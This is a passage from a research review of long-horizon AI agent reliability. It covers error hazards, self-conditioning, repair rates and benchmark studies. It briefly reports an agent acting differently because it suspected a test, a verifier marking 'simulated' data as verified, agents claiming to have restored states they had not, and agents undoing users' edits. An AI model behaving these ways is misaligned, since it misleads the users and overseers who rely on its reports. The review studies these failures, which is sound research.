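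Among runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. These included two monitors designed by other researchers and probes of the model's internal activations. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same pattern in models that reason about mathematics problems. A probe of a model's internal state after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within a problem, apparently because it had learned to recognise hard problems.

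Early predictions may be weak because the outcome isn't yet settled, not because the monitors are poor. Bulut cut off two small models partway through their reasoning and let them continue several times from the same point. At 148 of these points, the first four continuations had mixed results. After four more continuations, 55 of them still had between three and five successes out of eight. No monitor could reliably predict the result from those 55 points, since the same beginning led to both success and failure.

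Prediction gets better later in a run. Among 63,657 coding runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. We would expect this if many runs go wrong partway through, but it could also happen if early mistakes take time to become visible, so a rising AUROC does not measure a rising hazard. Prediction was also harder for stronger models. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

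Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that, with a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs early would help only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing tasks by expected difficulty worked far better. In one comparison with a budget of two million tokens, a strategy that favoured tasks a related model had often solved completed 162 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn completed 53.

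## Does one mistake make the next one more likely?

The cleanest way to test whether an agent's mistakes cause further mistakes is to plant a mistake in a model's context and compare what follows with a run without it. Final scores can't show such an effect, however many runs they come from. Step-by-step records can show that mistakes cluster, but clustering has other explanations. A run with five mistakes in a row may have included five hard steps, or one broken website may have caused all five.

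### Planting wrong answers in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. If the total is 57 and the word "doubt" stands for −64, the new total should be −7. The researchers scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that makes one mistake and then adds correctly for fifty turns is therefore counted as making one error.

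The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructed to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The error rate rose as the run went on, although a constant rate of about 4.5% per turn would have been enough to produce the turn-15 result.

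To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented histories in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so some of the loss comes from the longer context alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Hard steps or bad luck can't explain this second loss, because the researchers chose the errors. A model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

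Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer in "thinking" mode, which they had been trained to use through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model favor a correct result over a likely continuation. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped, since the models then worked out each turn afresh.

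In their reasoning, the thinking models also never referred back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers in this task because all the words were still in the context, so they could redo the sum from the start. An agent that has spent three hours on a codebase can't redo everything at each step, so it has to rely on its earlier work. The result shows that self-conditioning isn't inevitable, but today's reasoning agents may still be prone to it.

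The researchers also tried to reduce the effect without retraining:

- They asked models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new step. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.
- They kept only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and the shorter this sliding window, the better it did. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs to carry forward. An agent whose window had dropped the user's instructions would be in trouble.

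### Does the error rate run away?

Self-conditioning could make errors multiply without limit, or it could raise the error rate a little and then stop. Which of these happens depends on its strength. Suppose a model errs on 2% of turns when its history is clean, and its error rate rises by c percentage points for each percentage point of wrong answers in the history. In the long run the error rate settles at

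2% / (1 − c),

provided that c is below 1. If c is 0.5, the rate levels off at 4%. If c is 0.9, it levels off at 20%. Only at 1 or above does it keep climbing until most answers are wrong. Weak self-conditioning would therefore produce a hazard that rises early in a run and then flattens, which is hard to tell from a constant one in a short experiment.

This matters for agents because nobody has measured c for them. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores) resembled it. In one typical case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. But they picked these cases by searching the annotations for repeated mistakes, and repetition alone doesn't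 show that the record of the first mistake caused the second. An agent may also repeat itself because it doesn't know a better search term. The planted errors are much stronger evidence, but they come from a much simpler task.

### A wrong value that stays wrong

One mistake can also ruin a run without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning switched off. At each step, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code, say whether it had seen the code before, and write the next value of a counter that goes up by one. Its answers stayed in its context.

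In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never got the counter wrong. Serval then altered one of the model's past answers, about 100 steps in, to make the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When each message began with a reminder of the last correct value, the counter returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

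After the altered answer, every counter is wrong, but the model keeps adding one correctly, so it makes no new errors under the scoring used in the running-total experiment. This resembles the no-repair case in imitation learning theory, where bad steps pile up after the first mistake even though the chance of a first mistake at each step stays constant. A task that depends on the counter would fail just as surely as if the model had started making random errors, but the remedy is to restore the correct value rather than improve the model's arithmetic. Serval repeated the reminder before every message, so it isn't clear whether a single correction would have been enough.

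Real agent failures often look more like one early mistake carried forward than a series of separate errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, read the complete records of 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents and trace each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Most of the faults were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task, which the agents then relied on in later steps.

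The study covers only failed runs, and a fault can lengthen the run that contains it, so the 18% doesn't show that agents are at most risk early on. The mistakes of the agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner count as early largely because it spent the rest of the run waiting. If it had given up after five turns, the same mistakes would have come much later as a share of the run.

### The same steps, inside a longer task

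Zhao ran four experiments that catch models before their first wrong answer. Each task is a chain of small calculations. The prompt gives a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b, and the model computes

x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step k in turn. If the current value is 2 and the next entries are 3 and 1, the next value is 7. Every value is a single digit, and a chain of 24 steps is identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version. Zhao fixed the main analyses before seeing the results, used 100 new chains in each experiment, and ran every chain eight times at each length.

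In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. The first 24 calculations were the same in both versions. The model did worse with the longer version on 65 of the 100 chains, better on 17 and equally well on the rest.

Three further comparisons on the same model gave losses of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points. A second model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, was too accurate at 24 steps to show a difference, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. The share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step task. Some of those runs gave no readable answer, but the loss would still be at least 22.8 points if every unreadable answer at length 96 had been right.

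A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires more answers from the model. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave some runs long lists but added a sentence asking for only the first half of the values. The table splits the total loss into parts, in percentage points. A negative number means the change helped.

| Source of the loss | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
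|---|---|---|
| The extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More answers requested, extra sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for more than the whole loss for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to strain its context limit. Its wrong values often matched what it would have got by reading a number one or two places away from the right one, which suggests it lost its place in the list. However, chance matches are common with single digits, and Zhao devised this check after seeing the data. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 42% more text, which could have caused some of the errors.

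Too little reasoning per step is an unlikely cause here, because Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per requested step on the longer chains. Too little reasoning did seem to explain why models do worse on several questions at once.

These results also don't show that one error makes the next more likely, because Zhao's measure stops at the first wrong answer. On steps 19 to 24, Qwen3-8B went wrong in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Those percentages include only runs in which the first 18 answers were all correct, so the model had no earlier wrong answer to imitate or build on. It may still have made and corrected mistakes in its reasoning, which the scoring ignores. A similar but smaller loss of 3.6 points appeared when Zhao wrote out each calculation in full, so that no step used the result of another.

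The test with two checkpoints inside the long task, which doesn't need the prefix assumption, shows the hazard rising within a run in Zhao's data. In the first experiment, the share of runs still right at step 48 was 49.5 points below the share of same-chain pairs in which both runs were right at step 24, so at least some chains became riskier in the second half. On gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding shortfall at 96 steps was 13.2 points.

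When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task, so the arithmetic in the second half wasn't harder. Restarting both shortened the lists and removed the model's reasoning about the first half, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped.

So a hazard can rise within a run even though no mistake has made another more likely. The evidence comes from two fairly small models on one kind of puzzle, in which the model receives no feedback, so it may not apply to an agent that runs tests after each edit.

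### Unusual tool calls come in clusters

The most direct evidence for agents that use tools comes from *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026). Lee analysed public records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office, web and programming tasks that take about 20 turns on average. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0% and had mixed results in 22.5%.

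The mixed cases allow a comparison between good and bad runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the model's own family. Calls to any other tool count as unusual. After an unusual call, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for some runs having more unusual calls than others throughout.

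In one failed run, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub. It made the same first five tool choices as in its successful run, then switched to a different tool for fetching web pages. It made 32 more unusual calls and ended without writing the required file.

Unusual calls do cluster, and Lee describes this pattern as self-reinforcing drift and a cause of failure. But there are several reasons to doubt that each unusual call causes the next.

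An unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model may find a valid route that most others miss. Reading five pages with an uncommon browser tool counts as five unusual calls, though the agent made only one real choice. Agents also retried the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run later succeeded. If the tool was unusual, each retry adds to the cluster of unusual calls.

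An unusual call also raises the chance of another by nearly as much in successful runs (20.7 percentage points) as in failed ones (24.7), so most of the clustering has little to do with failure.

Earlier trouble in a run may cause both the unusual calls and the failure. For example, if a website stops responding halfway through, the agent has to use workarounds for the next ten calls and is also less likely to finish. Lee's method controls for differences that last for a whole run, but not for trouble that starts partway through. Lee accepts that some unobserved feature of a run could explain both the agent's choice of tools and the result.

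The size of the effect also points to causes beyond the last call. If only the last call mattered, an unusual call would raise the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, 5 at the one after and about 1 at the third. The effect would fade too quickly to build up over a run, and the chance of 32 further unusual calls in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Something longer-lasting must have kept GLM-4.6 making unusual calls, such as a wrong belief, a missing piece of information or a tool that kept failing.

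Lee's other main argument is that agents drift gradually instead of making one fatal choice early on, because successful and failed runs used similar sets of tools through the first half and clearly differed only later. But a run also scores worse for usual tools that it hasn't used. A run that never reaches the last stage won't have used the tools for that stage, so part of the late difference follows automatically from failing. Tool names also can't reveal a wrong belief, since an agent that misunderstands the right file uses the same tool as one that understands it. The late difference is therefore compatible with the early faults that Wang and colleagues found.

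### A simulated year of business

Vending-Bench, a benchmark by the AI testing company Andon Labs, is the best-known demonstration of agents derailing in very long runs. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run in the original version could exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original evaluation derailed in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

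The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts the agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after one simulated year. It adds complications such as delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Recent models mostly make money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages six runs per model, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

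It is hard to tell from an average balance whether any run derailed. Claude Opus 5.5's average of $9,235 could have come from six steady runs that each ended with about that much, or from five that ended with $11,000 and one that ended with $410. A low balance may also result from poor bargaining throughout a run, with no change in the error rate.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be a case of the latter. It came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs. The model suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. Its orders were also too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

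The suspicion was correct, so this isn't a case of one mistake causing others. The suspicion may explain the small orders, though the result doesn't prove it. If it does, one lasting belief cost the model money all year, much as one wrong counter value made every later entry in the ledger wrong. To find out whether agents in Vending-Bench become more error-prone over time, someone would have to score their individual decisions month by month.

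### Three causes of late errors

A model may make more errors late in a run because its context contains earlier errors, because the context is longer, or because the later steps are harder. In most agent runs, all three change together. After six hours, a coding agent's context holds several mistakes and a lot of text, and the codebase has grown. Controlled experiments can vary one cause at a time.

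| Cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in context | Right or wrong past answers, same turn (Sinha and colleagues) | Accuracy falls with more wrong answers, but not in Qwen3's thinking mode |
| Longer context | First turn or turn 100, all past answers right (Sinha and colleagues) | Accuracy falls, but hardly at all in the largest models |
| Longer context | Short or long lists, same 24 steps (Zhao) | 11.5 points fewer runs with all 24 steps right |
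| Harder later steps | Codes last seen 5 or 40 steps ago, or 150 (Serval) | About 5% missed at the short distances, 25% at 150 steps |

The last row comes from the ledger task, where the model had to recognise repeated codes. The hazard of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the task getting harder, since codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the run. For codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. The rest of the increase came from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a repeat. Across all 20 runs, there was 1 false alarm in the first half and 39 in the second. The second half had both more codes to confuse and a longer context, and either could have caused the false alarms.

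"Longer context" also covers more than one cause. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, which made the prompt only 14% longer at step 100. The counter, which had never failed before, now failed in all 20 runs, while the error rate for addition barely changed. A shorter block listing the codes already seen harmed the counter even more. The content of the extra text, and the part of the task it interferes with, can evidently matter more than its length.

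Each cause calls for a different remedy. If errors in the context cause later mistakes, the harness should remove or correct them, and a summary that repeats a wrong belief will preserve the problem. If the cause is the length of the context, an accurate summary helps by shortening it. Neither remedy helps much with a step that is hard because it depends on something from 300 steps ago, and deleting old text can make that step impossible. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, compared shortening the context with splitting the task into isolated steps, and found that isolation improved reliability more. But complete isolation also removes the surrounding information a model needs to detect an error, so the study's proposed method looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions.

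## How often do agents repair their mistakes, and would that make the hazard fall?

Mistakes don't have to accumulate if the agent repairs them. Repair may therefore be another explanation for a Weibull shape k below 1. Perhaps an agent gets through the early part of a task by overcoming problems, and its risk drops from then on. Ord suggested something similar for people, whose success falls especially slowly as tasks get longer. This explanation requires that agents repair mistakes often and that repair makes the hazard fall.

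### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues use a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed at each step. A contaminated run contains an error that the agent could still repair, whereas a failed run cannot be recovered. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails with probability b. With the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs an error (r = 0), compared with about 64% if r = 0.25.

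The model also determines the hazard. Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard at any step is b times u, the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. If every run starts clean, u and the hazard both start at zero. They rise as errors enter, then level off once u stays the same from one step to the next, which happens when

bu² − (q + r + b)u + q = 0.

Without repair, u levels off at q/b = 0.6 and the hazard levels off at 3% per step. With r = 0.25, u levels off at 0.09 and the hazard at about 0.5% per step. Steady repair therefore makes the hazard much lower and flatter, but it still never falls during a run.

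The hazard can fall if many runs start badly. Suppose the agent starts by misreading the task in 30% of runs. With r = 0.25, the hazard falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, and nine tenths of that drop happens in the first six steps. Without repair (r = 0), the hazard rises from 1.5% to 3%. For these values of q and b, the hazard falls only if the share of runs that start contaminated is above 9% when r = 0.25, or above 60% when r = 0.

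The hazard can also fall if the agent gets better at repair as it works. Suppose it can't repair anything for 50 steps, then finishes a set of tests that raises r to 0.25. The hazard climbs to about 2.5% by step 50, then drops to about 0.5% within the next ten steps. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say an agent settles into a task.

### What a low k can reveal about repair

A benchmark scores the final result rather than measuring this hazard directly. A run that is still contaminated by an error when the agent submits its work counts as a failure, even if the agent could have fixed the error with a little more time.

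The table shows how much this matters. Every run starts without errors, and a task of length N takes N steps. With a perfect final check, the agent fixes every repairable error before it submits; with no final check, it submits right after the last step. Each k is the shape parameter of the Weibull curve that passes through the success rates at 10 and 100 steps.

| Repair rate r | Hazard once level | Success at 100 steps, perfect final check | k | Success at 100 steps, no final check | k |
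|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 11% | 1.60 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 44% | 1.27 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 64% | 1.14 | 58% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 77% | 1.08 | 73% | 0.62 |

With no final check, an agent that repairs its errors can have a k close to the 0.6 that Ord considers typical. On a very short task, the agent has no time to repair an error before it submits, so each extra step lowers the success rate by nearly 3 percentage points. On longer tasks, the share of surviving runs with an open error has levelled off, and with r = 0.25 each extra step lowers the success rate by only about 0.5% of its current value. The success curve therefore flattens even though the risk of irreversible failure never falls during a run.

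More repair lowers k in this model, so the idea that a low k shows good error correction is partly right. But k is a poor measure of how good the correction is. It hardly changes when r doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, although the agent then fails 27% of 100-step tasks instead of 42%. Adding a perfect final check makes the agent better but raises k, while a habit of misreading instructions lowers it. With r = 0.25 and a perfect final check, k drops from 1.14 to 0.80 when 30% of runs are contaminated at the start. Frailty can also produce a low k without any repair. Finding out how often agents repair their mistakes therefore requires examining the steps within runs.

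### Why failed runs can't give a repair rate

Wang and colleagues did examine what happened within runs, but only in failed ones. In 72% of the 95 runs they had Claude annotate, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

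Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent returned to the same loop.

These results show how repair goes wrong, but not how often. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in each of 100 runs and repairs 80 of them. The 20 failed runs contain no successful repair, so someone who read only those would conclude that the agent never recovers. The annotated runs do contain some signs of repairs that this summary misses. In 11 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the step that people marked as decisive came before the fault that Claude identified. In most of these 11 runs, the earlier step was a real error that the agent repaired before a different error made the run fail.

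### How often runs recover

A study needs successful runs as well as failed ones to estimate how often agents recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent repaired. All 1,184 failed runs contained an error that the agent did not repair, so about 27% of runs with at least one error succeeded.

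Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a study of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Both studies rely heavily on Terminal-Bench, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rahman and colleagues also call their recovery findings directional because they come from smaller samples than the main results.

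Both figures are shares of runs, not of mistakes, so a run in which the agent repairs four errors but fails because of the fifth counts as unrecovered. In the three-state model with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the agent repairs five out of six errors, but 36% of its 100-step runs fail. The repair rate per mistake is probably well above 30%, but these studies don't report it.

Some mistakes don't need repairing. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 6.3% of the annotated segments of successful runs, compared with 17.4% in failed ones. If an agent misreads a web page but never uses it, the mistake may not affect the answer.

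### Correct steps on top of an old error

Rahman and colleagues also have labels for individual steps, which at first seem to show rapid recovery. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference arises because wrong steps come disproportionately from hard runs. Still, agents often follow a wrong step with a correct one. If the chance of another wrong step stays the same throughout a streak of wrong steps, the average streak lasts 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use.

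Yet most runs with a mistake failed, and 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. The agents had resumed making sensible decisions without fixing the effects of their earlier mistakes, much as Qwen3-8B kept adding one correctly to a counter that was already wrong. Counting a correct step as a repair would give an r of around 0.6 for software engineering, which is far too high.

Such an error can stay hidden for many steps. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the problem until step 23, when the version control software reported that the folder was not a repository.

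### Early errors and late signals

In that study, decisive errors generally came early in a run. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The agent had one step left for repair in the median run, but more than ten in 239 runs.

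A constant hazard is enough to put most decisive errors near the start of a run, so early errors don't imply a falling hazard. If the chance of a decisive error were 9.4% at every step, half of the errors would occur by step 7 and the average would be step 10.6, not far from the actual average of 11.9. This comparison is rough because it uses only failed runs and pools tasks of different difficulty.

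Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, counting only responses before the point of no return. This counting rule may explain part of the gap. A successful run has no point of no return, so a response at any time counts, but in a failed run the first signal often comes too late for a response to count.

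Responding to an error also isn't enough if the agent misdiagnoses it. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent detected an error but spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after the point of no return. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Feedback from the environment probably explains some of the differences between kinds of work. According to Rahman and colleagues, software engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, helped by tests that failed until the code was right. Agents in computer-use tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the entire gap to better feedback. Still, the gap suggests that the repair rate r depends on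 both the agent and its environment, and that the same model could have a high rate in one environment and a low rate in another.

### Restarting agents after a known mistake

A more direct test is to start an agent from a state that already contains an error and see what it does. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks, many involving several applications. Annotators identified the step where each run went wrong. The researchers then restored the computer to its state right after that step, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue with its own history and no warning about the error.

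Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task from 24% of these states, GPT 5.5 from 22% and Kimi-K3 from 12%. The other three models stayed below 5%. The agent showed that it had noticed a problem in only 20% to 38% of attempts, depending on the model.

These rates are probably lower than the repair rate for ordinary mistakes. All the states come from runs that had already failed, so mistakes that a model usually repairs are underrepresented. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch, which left only 27 failures, presumably on the tasks that were hardest for it.

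The chance of recovery also fell as the error got older.

| Steps since the mistake | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| 15 | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 0% | 6% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so Hu and colleagues attribute the final drop largely to losing the screenshot that showed the mistake. For the strongest models, the evidence for a sudden collapse is weak. The percentages and totals imply that Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven states at 25 steps, and that GPT 5.5 had five at 20 and 25 steps combined. If Opus's true recovery rate were still 18%, it would fail all seven about a quarter of the time. Chance is less likely to explain why all six models had zero recoveries.

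If older errors are harder to repair, r falls as errors age, which counts against the self-correction explanation. Agents fix the easy errors quickly, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones they are unlikely to fix. Contaminated runs then build up for longer, and the hazard takes longer to level off.

### Noticing is only part of the problem

Hu and colleagues repeated each attempt with two kinds of hint. Telling the three strongest models that they had made an earlier error raised their combined recovery rate from 18% to 24%. Telling them where the error was and what kind it was raised the rate to 37%. Finding the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than realizing there was one, but the models usually failed to recover even when told where it was.

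The difficulty of repair is clearest when an error has spread across several applications. Without hints, agents went back to the application where the error began in 33% of runs, and in the rest they patched the later results. When told where the error was, they went back in 93% of runs. In both cases, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they went back.

Models have trouble finding errors even when that is their only task. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. It gave a warning before that point in fewer than 9% of failed runs. Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models whole runs to read, and none correctly identified the first mistake in more than a third of the software engineering or computer-use runs.

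*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoided the bias of sampling only failures by starting from successful runs. The researchers pushed the agent off course with a few unhelpful actions and tested whether it restored the computer to its earlier state. Agents rarely did this unprompted, and EvoCUA-32B, a model specialised in computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking the models to return to the earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so they could evidently do more than they attempted on their own.

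This is a stricter test than a benchmark's, since an agent can often complete a task without returning to an earlier state. An agent that has opened the wrong menu, for example, may be able to carry on from there. Agents may therefore repair their mistakes more often than they restore the earlier state.

Attempts at repair can also do damage. With a recovery procedure added, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on full tasks rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, either change could be due to chance. But Bang and colleagues saw agents continue as if they had restored the earlier state when they hadn't. In the three-state model, a failed repair like this would leave the run contaminated or make failure more likely.

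Agents seem much more willing to undo other people's changes than their own. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a user edits the code while an agent is working on it. In a small diagnostic sample, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit in 90% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 80%. Some runs still failed after the agent challenged the edit, because the agent also had to produce a correct fix and check it. A user's edit may be easier to spot than the agent's own wrong assumption because it is a visible change to a file.

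### Are newer models better at repair?

Early evidence points to a large improvement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's o1, released a year later. They caution that o1's failures came from harder tasks. But o1 also failed less often overall, so this kind of failure became rarer both across all runs and as a share of failures. However, the number of runs abandoned too early, which is also a failure to repair, rose from 8 to 16.

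In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo attempted 2,294 software tasks with a tool that checked the syntax of each edit, and 52% of the runs had at least one failed edit. An edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once a first attempt had failed. These figures imply that about 78% of first attempts succeeded. The chance of eventual success fell further with each failure. Failed attempts may have confused the model, as self-conditioning would predict, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail repeatedly.

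Zhao and colleagues still found repetition in the models they studied, most of which date from 2025. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mainly repeated the same unsuccessful approach after passing the point of no return. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier tally because the tasks and definitions differ.

The newest results may understate how much repair has improved alongside general ability. Hu and colleagues found that success from a clean start ranged from 5% for OpenCUA-72B to 85% for GPT 5.5, while awareness of inherited mistakes rose only from 20% to 38%. But each model was tested on its own failures. If GPT 5.5 noticed and fixed a mistake during a successful run, that mistake never entered the sample. A better model could therefore repair far more of its mistakes and still score only slightly higher on the ones that remain.

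To compare old and new models fairly, researchers would need to give them the same errors. If they also placed those errors at different points in a run and checked for repair the same number of steps later, they could see whether agents get better at repair as they work. Self-correction can explain a hazard that keeps falling only if agents improve in this way.

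## How do a task's structure and the measure of its length matter?

An agent's success curve could flatten on longer tasks even if its ability to repair errors never changed during a run, because the tasks themselves may change with length. Compared with a one-hour task, a four-hour task may take no longer to set up, involve more repetition, or contain fewer hard decisions per hour.

### Tasks as chains of subtasks

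The baseline for these explanations is Ord's chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. Ord points out that if the hazard per human minute is constant, an hour of work has the same chance of success whether it is one task, six ten-minute tasks, or any other mix that adds up to an hour.

An agent's success curve can be exponential whether its failures are random or determined by the task. The agent might have a 2% chance of failing any subtask, or it might always complete 98% of the kinds of subtask and never complete the rest. Either way, it would complete 36% of tasks with 50 subtasks. But in the second case the task determines the outcome, so repeated runs always end the same way. METR's results fall between the two cases, since about one in six sets of repeated runs includes both successes and failures.

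If missing skills cause most failures, a newer model's lower hazard means it has learned more kinds of subtask, probably by practising similar ones. Practice on software might then do little to lower its hazard in other work.

### How structure can bend the curve

Some of a task's difficulty may come only once, at the start, when the agent has to understand the request and set up its tools. Hamilton mentions "infant mortality" as a name for a falling hazard, which fits well here because runs that get past the start face a lower risk of failure. Like the misread instructions in the earlier example, this early difficulty lowers k.

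Long tasks may also be repetitive. An agent that can convert one file can probably convert the next fifty, so only new kinds of subtask add risk. If a task twice as long contains only 1.5 times as many kinds of subtask, k is 0.58. Within a run, the hazard would fall as new kinds became rarer.

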